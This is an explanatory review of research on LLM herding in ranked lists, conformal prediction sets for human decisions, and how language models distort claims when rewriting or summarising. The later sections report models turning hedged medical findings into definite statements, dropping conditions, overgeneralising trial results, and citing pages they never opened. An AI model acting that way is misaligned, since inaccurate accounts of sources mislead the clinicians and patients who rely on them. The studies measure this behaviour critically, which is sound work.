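Many online lists put the most popular items first, so each reader's choice affects what later readers see. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in the Music Lab experiments, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants in those experiments could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs. Some groups could see how often their earlier members had downloaded each song, while comparison groups saw no counts. In one experiment the songs appeared in a randomly arranged grid, and in the other the groups with counts saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top.

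| Correlation of songs' popularity | Counts in a random grid | Counts in a sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| With popularity in the group without counts | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Between the first 30 people and everyone later in the group | 0.32 | 0.72 |

With the sorted list, the first 30 people's choices predicted later downloads better than the songs' appeal to people who saw no counts did. With the grid, appeal was the better predictor. Sorting probably explains much of the difference, but the change from a grid to a single column may have contributed too.

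The comparison group for the sorted list saw the songs in a column in random order, without counts. They still strongly favoured songs near the top, although position gave no information about quality. Participants in that experiment listened to an average of 3.6 songs, so many may never have considered the titles further down. This fits the attention explanation better than the idea that people thought the top songs were best.

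Most of the 13 language models that Hashemi and colleagues tested chose about equally from all positions when the songs were in random order. But the models were generally influenced more than people were by how many others had chosen each song, which shows that a reader can follow popularity without favouring the top of the page. The comparison with people is rough, because the models read the lyrics of new songs while people listened to music.

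Early leads partly faded among people. In 15 of the 16 groups with counts, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Readers can therefore correct a poor ranking to some extent if they keep trying items lower down and their choices change the order. Hiring lists rarely offer that chance, because recruiters never find out how the applicants they didn't interview would have done.

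### How to build a prediction set

A designer can also show several answers together without ranking them. The simplest way is a fixed-length list, such as the three answers with the highest scores. The list is equally long for easy and hard cases, so its length does not show how uncertain the system is. In a prediction set, the number of answers varies from case to case.

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, called coverage. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain split conformal prediction, a common version that uses an already trained model and a separate group of calibration cases with known answers.

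Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage. For each case, it takes the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1 to get an error score. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 80%, the score is 0.20. The hospital then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses this rule to choose one as the cutoff:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.90 \rceil = 90$$

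Here *n* is the number of calibration cases, α is the accepted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the 90th smallest score is 0.65, then for each new patient the hospital keeps every diagnosis with an error score of at most 0.65, meaning a probability of at least 35%. For the breathless patient, the set contains pneumonia (46%) and pulmonary embolism (41%) but not heart failure (13%).

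The 90% coverage comes from counting. Suppose the new patient and the 99 earlier ones are "exchangeable", meaning that any order of the 100 cases was equally likely. Then the error score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case the set includes the diagnosis. The model's probabilities do not need to be calibrated for this to hold. Bad probabilities make the sets less useful, often by making them larger, but do not reduce the coverage.

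The coverage target counts all omissions equally, however harmful they are. For a patient with a 60% chance of pneumonia, 25% of embolism and 15% of heart failure, the set would include only pneumonia. Yet in the earlier example, a scan for embolism was worth ordering at any probability above 10%.

### Prediction sets compared with fixed lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), 450 people each did one of three tasks: identifying objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or the kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw lists of exactly three answers and 50 saw conformal sets. The researchers used calibration data to match how often the lists and sets contained the correct answer, and told participants this rate. Everyone learned the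 correct answer after each response.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer was right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Fixed list contained the right answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Conformal set contained the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average number of answers in conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Accuracy gain from fixed lists over no help (standard deviations) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
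| Gain from conformal sets over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain from conformal sets over fixed lists | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

All these gains were statistically significant except the gain from fixed lists over no help when people classified objects. For emotions, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only at classifying names.

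Choosing from the sets was still difficult. The emotion sets contained the right answer about 92% of the time, but people picked it only 59% of the time. Always taking the model's top answer would have been right 67% of the time. This strategy would also have been more accurate than people with sets at classifying names, but not at identifying objects. When Cresswell and colleagues tried another version of the emotion sets, with the same target coverage but an average of 2.77 answers, people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. People were about as accurate as before at each set size, but fewer sets contained only one answer.

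Single-answer sets gave people the biggest advantage over fixed lists, but this may have come partly from seeing the model's top answer. The fixed lists showed three answers without scores or any indication of which one the model ranked highest. A single-answer set showed people the top answer, as a ranked list would also have done. The experiment is good evidence that sets of varying size are better than unranked lists of three, but it did not compare them with a ranked list that included probabilities.

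People chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the set was supposed to contain the correct one. For emotions, both figures were 92%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the size of the sets may help people see when to trust them. But the matching averages do not show that people rejected the sets that lacked the correct answer. Someone could choose outside the set 8% of the time and do so mostly when the correct answer was inside it.

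*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with ranked answers and scores. In the experiment, 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from about 1,000 labels. They saw either no predictions, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set. Four of the photographs were ordinary, and the researchers had altered the other 12 with effects such as blur, snow or frost that made the model less accurate.

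For ordinary photographs, people were no more accurate with sets than with scored lists, and sometimes less. For degraded photographs, Hullman and colleagues report that sets improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points over scored lists, probably because the model's top answers and probabilities were less reliable on images unlike those it had learned from. The sets still usually contained the right label, but they had to be much larger to do so.

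When there are many possible answers, a set can be too large to be useful. For the 25,000 ordinary photographs available to Zhang and colleagues, 56% of the sets contained at most one label, but nearly 5% contained more than 100. A person who sees 100 labels learns that the model is very unsure, but gets little help choosing one. Some participants used the sets to check an answer they already had in mind, which is feasible even with a long set. Others looked through the set for possibilities before studying the image.

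The two experiments therefore agree more than their main results suggest. A set that varies in size gives people information that a list of three answers without scores does not. The size adds less when the model's probabilities are reliable and people can see them.

### What 90% coverage means for one patient

It is tempting to read a 90% set as having a 90% chance of containing this patient's diagnosis. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95% set containing diseases B and D in this way, as meaning that the disease is one of them with 95% probability. The screens in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment also told people that there was a "92% probability" that the answer was one of those shown. Hullman and colleagues object that the guarantee is only an average over many patients and many possible groups of calibration cases. The difference is between

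$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 0.90 \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \geq 0.90$$

where *Y* is the right answer, *X* is the information about a patient and *C*(*X*) is the set. Split conformal prediction guarantees the inequality on the left. The one on the right would have to hold for each patient's particular record *x*, and no useful method can guarantee that without further assumptions about the data.

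Suppose 900 of every 1,000 patients have typical symptoms, and the sets include the right diagnosis for 95% of them. The other 100 have unusual symptoms, and the sets include the right diagnosis for only 45% of them. Overall, the sets include the right diagnosis for 855 + 45 = 900 patients, which is exactly the guaranteed 90%. But a doctor who trusts that 90% when seeing a patient with unusual symptoms is relying on a set that has a 55% chance of leaving out the right diagnosis.

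The simple 35% cutoff can produce identical sets for very different patients. Suppose one patient has a 98% chance of pneumonia and a 1% chance of each of the other conditions, while another has a 36% chance of pneumonia, 34% of embolism and 30% of heart failure. Both get a set that contains only pneumonia, with a stated coverage of 90%. A patient with chances of 34%, 33% and 33% would get an empty set. The method used in both experiments is less prone to this because it adds up the probabilities of the most likely answers instead of judging each one separately. For Zhang and colleagues' ordinary photographs, sets of every size contained the right label about 95% to 98% of the time. But coverage may still vary across types of patient or photograph, even when it is similar across set sizes.

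Rare answers are especially likely to be left out, since a system can miss most of them and still maintain its average success rate. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses two simulated readers to test ways to reduce this risk. One always recognises the right answer if the set contains it, and the other picks from the set at random. The paper's method raised accuracy for the answers where it had been lowest, and lowered it only slightly where it had been highest. Real readers probably fall between the two simulated ones, but may do worse than either if they reject a rare answer because it is unfamiliar.

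The number of calibration cases also affects how close coverage comes to the target. If a hospital calibrates once on 99 patients and then uses the same cutoff for everyone, its long-run coverage will depend on which patients those were, varying around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 900 cases. More cases will not help if the patients change, as when flu season brings a different mix of illnesses, because the new patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Designers can also set a separate target for each patient group, but every group then needs enough calibration cases.

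A set also does not show which of its answers is more likely, so readers who see the same set can reasonably reach different decisions. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies people might use. For the breathless patient, a doctor who assumes pneumonia and embolism are equally likely puts embolism at 50% and orders the scan. A very cautious doctor compares the worst outcome of each choice, a loss of 10 from missing an embolism or 1 from scanning, and also orders the scan.

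A third doctor starts with estimates of 60% for pneumonia, 5% for embolism and 35% for heart failure. After seeing the set, the doctor divides the 90% between pneumonia and embolism in proportion to those estimates, which gives embolism 0.90 × 5/65, or about 7%. That is below the 10% threshold, so the doctor skips the scan. The set included embolism but did not show that the model's estimate for it was 41%.

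Recent theory is clearer about what to do for people who want to limit the worst outcome. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and others that the cautious doctor's rule is best for one kind of risk-averse decision. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) works out the best decisions and sets together for someone who wants to minimise expected loss under the least favourable probabilities that the coverage allows. The set alone does not determine what a doctor should do to get the best results on average.

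Letting people choose only from the answers in a set limits how they can misuse it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Straitouri and Rodriguez found that people labelled images more accurately under this restriction than when they could choose any of 16 labels. But the restriction stops people from correcting the system when the right answer is missing from the set, which happens about one time in ten at 90% coverage.

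Printing 46% and 41% beside the two diagnoses would give all three doctors the information they lacked. It would also require calibrated probabilities, which the conformal method did not need.

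## How rewriting and summarising change a claim

A doctor can use the figures 46% and 41% only if the text they receive still contains those figures or words that express them. Language models now rewrite or summarise many documents before they reach their readers. A model may shorten a radiology report for the next doctor, put it into plain words for the patient, or turn a scientific paper into a news item.

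A rewrite can drop a claim, make it more certain or make it broader. Suppose a radiologist writes, "The opacity may represent pneumonia. Pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded." A summary that mentions only the possible pneumonia drops the second claim. A summary that reads "The opacity is pneumonia; embolism cannot be excluded" keeps both claims but makes the first more certain. A summary of a drug trial makes a claim broader if it changes "patients in this trial had lower blood sugar after 26 weeks on the drug" to "the drug lowers blood sugar in patients". Neither sentence has a hedge, but the second also covers people, doses and lengths of treatment that the trial didn't test.

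These changes can occur separately or together. "The drug may lower blood sugar in patients" is broader than the trial result but less certain. A dropped claim leaves no wording to compare, so a program that deleted every doubtful claim from a report could score perfectly on a test that measured only the certainty of the remaining claims.

### Comparing two versions of a sentence

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty distortion, a change in how certainly a text states a claim after a model rewrites it. They gave the original sentence and the rewrite, labelled only as Text A and Text B, to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which rated which text stated its main finding more confidently on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B".

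The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, because language models can favour whichever text comes first or second. If both answers pointed the same way but differed in strength, the researchers took the weaker one. If they pointed in opposite directions, the pair counted as a tie. The distortion rate is the share of pairs with any shift:

$$CD = \frac{n_{\text{up}} + n_{\text{down}}}{n}$$

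Here *n* is the number of pairs, *n*_up is the number in which the rewrite was more certain than the original, and *n*_down is the number in which it was less certain.

Earlier tools scored each text separately and barely distinguished between texts near the top of the scale. One gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Comparing the texts directly worked better. In a test on sentences edited to be more or less certain, an early version of the judge identified the right direction for 91 of 100 strengthened sentences and 99 of 100 weakened ones. But it also reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that should have had none, nine of them towards greater certainty. That version, which had three answer options instead of five, would therefore have given even a perfectly faithful rewriter a nonzero score.

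Belem and colleagues then compared the judge with 129 people, who each rated 20 pairs from a pool of 240. People agreed with one another only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge therefore tracks the average rating at least as well as one person would.

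This result supports using the measure to order pairs from the largest drop in certainty to the largest rise. It is weaker evidence for where to set the threshold for counting a difference, because a judge who rated every rewrite slightly too high would have much the same rank correlation. The pairs also came from scientific findings, so the check does not cover the radiology sentences in the same study.

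### How often certainty changes

The researchers asked five models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them for *The New York Times*. They also asked the models to paraphrase 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports or simplify them for a patient.

| Share of rewrites with changed certainty | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
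|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these shifts were slight. If we count only rewrites that were "clearly" more or less certain, the rates for news fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The radiology sample also contained far more hedging than ordinary reports, because the researchers chose half its sentences for their uncertain wording.

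When paraphrasing, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama on the radiology sentences, where it lowered certainty more often than it raised it. The radiology result reversed when Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with a classifier trained on human ratings, with Llama raising certainty in 11.8% of paraphrases and lowering it in 1.2%.

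Hedged sentences have more room to become certain than confident ones, so the excess of upward shifts could reflect the choice of sentences. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences with the most certain quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also raised certainty in about 20% of the most certain sentences.

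### Five rounds of paraphrase and larger models

Text is often rewritten more than once, as when a doctor pastes an AI summary into a letter that another program then shortens. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original. Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round, but in radiology sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating while decreases stayed about level. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present".

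The errors built up more slowly than they would have if each round had an independent 20% chance of permanently strengthening a sentence. At that rate, 67% of the sentences would be more certain after five rounds. Some sentences probably have nothing to strengthen. The radiology sources had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, which may explain why the radiology sources kept changing for longer, but the study did not test this.

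The researchers also ran larger models on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. Subtracting the upward shifts they report from the total gives the downward ones:

| | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology: raised | Radiology: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
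| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Larger Claude models strengthened fewer news sentences. The larger Gemini model changed the certainty of fewer sentences than the smaller one, but only because it weakened fewer. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in news twice as often as it raised it, so the strong overall tendency to overstate does not hold for every model and task. The judge belongs to the same family as the GPT models and might have favoured them, but the separate classifier also found more downward than upward shifts in GPT-5.4 mini's news rewrites, which makes such bias less likely.

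### Whole documents

In a longer text, a model can merge, reorder or omit claims, so a judge must first match sentences in the rewrite to those in the source. Belem and colleagues added this matching step and applied it to 500 scientific abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of matched claims in the abstracts, and raised it 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of matched sentences.

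These results are much less certain than the ones for single sentences, because nobody has checked the document measure against independent human ratings. The researchers tested the medical version on 160 sentence pairs with known differences, but they also used those pairs to improve its instructions. They didn't run a similar test for the abstracts. The lower rates don't show that models handle documents better than sentences, because most sentences in an X-ray report are plain observations that express little uncertainty, and the measure doesn't count a claim as distorted if the model left it out.

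### Hedges in clinical notes

Omissions matter more in clinical summaries. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a test from 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program searched the documents for about 90 phrases such as "likely" and "cannot exclude", and linked each phrase to the condition it described. This produced 9,184 pairs, such as "possible" with "pneumonia".

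Three models then wrote either a handoff summary for another clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. Du and colleagues measured how many conditions were still mentioned and, of those, how many kept the same level of certainty and how many had become definite statements. They ran each task once with a basic prompt and once with a longer one that told the model to add nothing, preserve the level of detail and not turn hedged statements into definite ones. In each table cell, the first figure is for the basic prompt and the second is for the longer one.

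| | Condition still mentioned | Same certainty, if mentioned | Stated as definite, if mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% |
| Handoff summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
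| Handoff summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
| Handoff summary, gpt-oss-120b | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all the original pairs for which the summary kept both the condition and its certainty. This share was 11% to 24% with the basic prompt and 16% to 42% with the longer one. A good summary leaves things out, so not every missing condition is an error. But a clinician who reads only the summary cannot tell whether it left out something unimportant or a possible embolism that nobody has ruled out.

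Extraction errors affect these figures. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the extracted pairs and found that 82% had both the right phrase and the right condition. If the error rate was the same among the conditions that the models kept, and every wrong pair counted as a failure, correcting for the errors would raise the basic-prompt rates for unchanged certainty from 34–46% to about 41–56%. Extraction errors therefore could not explain most of the loss.

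The five-level scale is a more serious problem. It runs from "certain absent" through "probable", "possible" and "indeterminate" to "non-asserted", which covers conditions that a doctor plans to check. It has no level for "certain present". More than a third of the pairs (3,233) are "certain absent", such as "no pneumonia", and so contain no uncertainty to preserve. The scale also ranks how firmly the writer commits to a statement, not how likely the condition is. A change from "probable pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" therefore moves one level, the same as a change from "possible" to "probable", even though it reverses the diagnosis.

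Du and colleagues explain how they found each condition in the rewritten text, but not how they decided its new level of certainty. If they searched for the same 90 or so phrases, they would have missed many faithful rewrites. The list includes "may be" and "might be" but not "may have", so "you may have pneumonia" could count as a definite statement. So could "the scan did not show pneumonia". If "certain absent" pairs made up 35% of the conditions that the models kept, and the search misread half of them, those errors would account for about 18 of the roughly 40 percentage points recorded as definite statements. Versions written for patients would be affected most, since they use more everyday wording.

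The test also has smaller inconsistencies. "Possible" and "could be" appear on the lists for two levels. The four outcomes (same certainty, definite, more certain and less certain) should cover every surviving condition, but they add up to only 84% to 93%. The test is good evidence that these models drop conditions and weaken or remove hedges, and that the longer prompt helped. Its estimate that two in five surviving conditions became definite statements still needs to be checked by people who read the rewrites.

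A second study looked at hedges in X-ray reports. Ansari (2026), in *The Slop Paradox*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways and counted hedges with 18 word patterns. Only 94 of the originals contained any. For each of these, the loss was

$$H = 1 - \min\left(\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}},\,1\right)$$

where *h*_old and *h*_new are the numbers of hedges before and after. A report that went from two hedges to one would score 0.5.

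| | Record summary | Standardised report | Teaching case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of hedges | 43.7% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| Loss of medical terms | 51.4% | 26.8% | 29.3% |
| Length compared with original | 0.7 times | 4.6 times | 3.7 times |

The averages combine reports with very different results. In most reports, the standardised and teaching versions lost no hedges by this count, but in others they lost all of them. Many originals probably had only one hedge, as the reports averaged 41 words.

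In the first two rows, hedges appear to have disappeared at about the same rate as medical terms. In the record summaries, many hedges may have disappeared because the model dropped the whole finding, which makes the report less complete but doesn't make the remaining claims more certain. The word patterns also omit "likely", so changing "probable pneumonia" to "likely pneumonia" would count as removing a hedge. Ansari's results show that cautious wording often disappears, but they do not show that models remove it selectively.

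### From the patients in a trial to patients in general

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) studied whether summaries make claims broader. Ten models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals, producing 4,900 summaries. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

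The researchers looked for three kinds of generalisation. A generic claim describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it applies to, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense claim takes a finding that the original reported in the past tense and states it as a standing fact. An action-guiding claim turns a finding into advice, as when evidence for a Mediterranean diet becomes a statement that doctors should consider it. The researchers counted a text as "generalised" if it contained at least one of these.

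Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalised. The next table shows how many more of each model's 100 summaries were generalised. The "step by step" prompt asked the model to work systematically, and the "accuracy" prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
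| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

With the simple prompt, the figures for the other four were 31 for Llama 2, 21 for ChatGPT-4.5, 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and −1 for Claude 2.

Some of the changes were substantial. One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It dropped the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general claim that the drug is safe.

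Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with the experts who summarise articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalised, for example, that would imply about 68% of the models', which is a little over twice the experts' share rather than nearly five times. The experts were writing for other specialists, and journalists or press officers might have generalised more.

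### Whether the present tense makes a claim broader

The results depend heavily on verb tense. For the four older models, the headline measure of generalisation is in effect a count of tense changes. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for these models into eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that became generalised equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, for example, had 41 of each. This is probably because generic claims are in the present tense by definition and advice usually is too, so a summary with either also has a present-tense claim.

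A change of tense can broaden a claim. One abstract stated that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. GPT-3.5's version was that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats, which seems to apply to all coffee drinkers, not just those in the study.

In other cases, little changes except the tense. In another abstract, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" but kept the same population, comparison and cautious verb. Many writers use the present tense for published results as a matter of style, and a past-tense claim can still be broad, as in "the drug worked in every group."

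How broad a present-tense claim sounds also depends on the reader. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople judged generic claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" to apply more widely than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as broader still. A scientist may therefore regard a switch to the present tense as a harmless change of style when it leads patients to expect a treatment to work more widely.

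A better measure would compare what each version covers, including the people, dose, period and comparison group. The dulaglutide summary would fail badly on this measure and the surgery summary would mostly pass, though both count as overgeneralised under Peters and Chin-Yee's measure.

### Research reports by later models

Newer systems search the web and combine many documents into one report, which creates more ways to overstate a result. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven such systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They use "smoothing" to mean drawing conclusions stronger or broader than the cited documents support, so their measure combines certainty with scope.

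For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for limits and contrary evidence. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, the share of conclusions at or above that level was:

| System | Score of 3 or more |
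|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–69% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These shares may be too high. A person independently scored a sample of 73 conclusions and gave a 3 or above to only 62% of those that the judge had scored 3 or above. The ranking of systems is more trustworthy than the exact rates because the same judge scored every system.

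A recurring error in summaries, though not in rewrites of a single sentence, is to combine findings that each have a sound citation into a claim that no citation supports. For example, one report claimed that three techniques for speeding up AI models would together allow very large models to run without becoming slow. Each technique had saved time in some setting, but nobody had tested them together.

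### Instructions and temperature

Studies seem to disagree about whether asking a model to be careful helps. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 compared with the simple prompt. With Du and colleagues' longer prompt, the share of surviving conditions that kept their original certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points.

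The prompts gave different instructions. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" does not mention tense, scope or hedges, and a model could follow it while changing "reduced" to "reduces". Du and colleagues prohibited turning hedged statements into definite ones. They also asked for the original level of detail, so the gain cannot be attributed to the prohibition alone. The models also mentioned more of the original conditions.

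Summary length may partly explain why the accuracy prompt led to more summaries being counted as generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a whole summary as generalised if it contained even one generalised claim. If each claim had a 15% chance of being generalised, 39% of summaries with three claims would count, compared with 62% of summaries with six. A prompt that made summaries more thorough could therefore raise the share counted as generalised without making any individual claim more likely to be generalised. The researchers suggest instead that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. They did not test this, and the accuracy prompt had the opposite effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

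Belem and colleagues added instructions one at a time, which separates their effects better. Telling the models to preserve meaning and not to hallucinate reduced upward and downward shifts in certainty about equally. Adding an instruction to preserve the degree of certainty roughly balanced the two. With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Even if overstatements and understatements balance on average, a patient can still be told "definite" when the original said "possible". Some of the remaining distortion may be noise in the measure.

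A model also needs the source text to follow an instruction to match its claims to the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, the models relied on search results. The researchers then varied whether the models had the full documents and whether the prompt included that instruction.

| Conclusions scoring 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
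|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, the combination worked much better than either change alone. The improved reports had slightly fewer main conclusions than the originals but were longer, so the models did not improve them simply by writing less.

The findings on temperature conflict more directly. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion was 9% to 20% higher at 0 than at 1, and that most of the extra shifts were towards greater certainty.

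Both results are possible if a low temperature exaggerates whatever the model already tends to do. Suppose a model is choosing between a confident wording, with probability *p* at a temperature of 1, and a cautious one. At temperature *T*, the chance of the confident wording is

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

If *p* is 60%, the chance rises to 64% at a temperature of 0.7 and to 100% at zero. If *p* is 40%, it falls to 36% at 0.7 and to 0% at zero. Lowering the temperature would therefore help when the model's most likely wording is faithful and hurt when it is not. The most likely wording may often be the confident one when rewriting news, but may keep the source's past tense when summarising an abstract plainly.

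No experiment has tested this explanation, and the studies also differed in their models, tasks and outcomes. Du and colleagues used a temperature of zero throughout and still found heavy losses. Someone who wants to keep hedges would do better to test both settings on their own documents than to follow Peters and Chin-Yee's general advice to use zero.

### Why models strengthen claims

Compression is the simplest explanation for why rewrites sound more certain, but it is only part of the cause. Hedges take up space, and a sentence usually makes sense without them. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, but several models also raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original length. Ansari's standardised reports and teaching cases lost hedges even though they were about four times as long as the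 originals.

Genre also affects how certain a claim sounds. When asked to write for a newspaper, Claude and Gemini often presented tentative evidence as an established result by opening with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". Human journalists do this too. By the same measure, 23.9% of the human-written news versions of these findings changed the certainty, compared with 44% to 75% for the models, though the journalists had more context and different aims. Genre cannot explain why plain paraphrases changed certainty so often.

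The effect of writing for patients is less clear. Du and colleagues found more distortion in patient versions than in summaries for clinicians. But in Belem and colleagues' study, four of the five models distorted certainty less when simplifying a sentence for a patient than when paraphrasing it. The simplification prompt told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation, while the paraphrasing prompt did not, so the difference may come from those instructions more than from the audience.

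Preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, may also teach models to drop hedges if raters like confident answers. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which a preference for confident wording appeared after this kind of training. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies compared the same model's rewriting before and after preference training. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they already agree with, and found no meaningful relationship.

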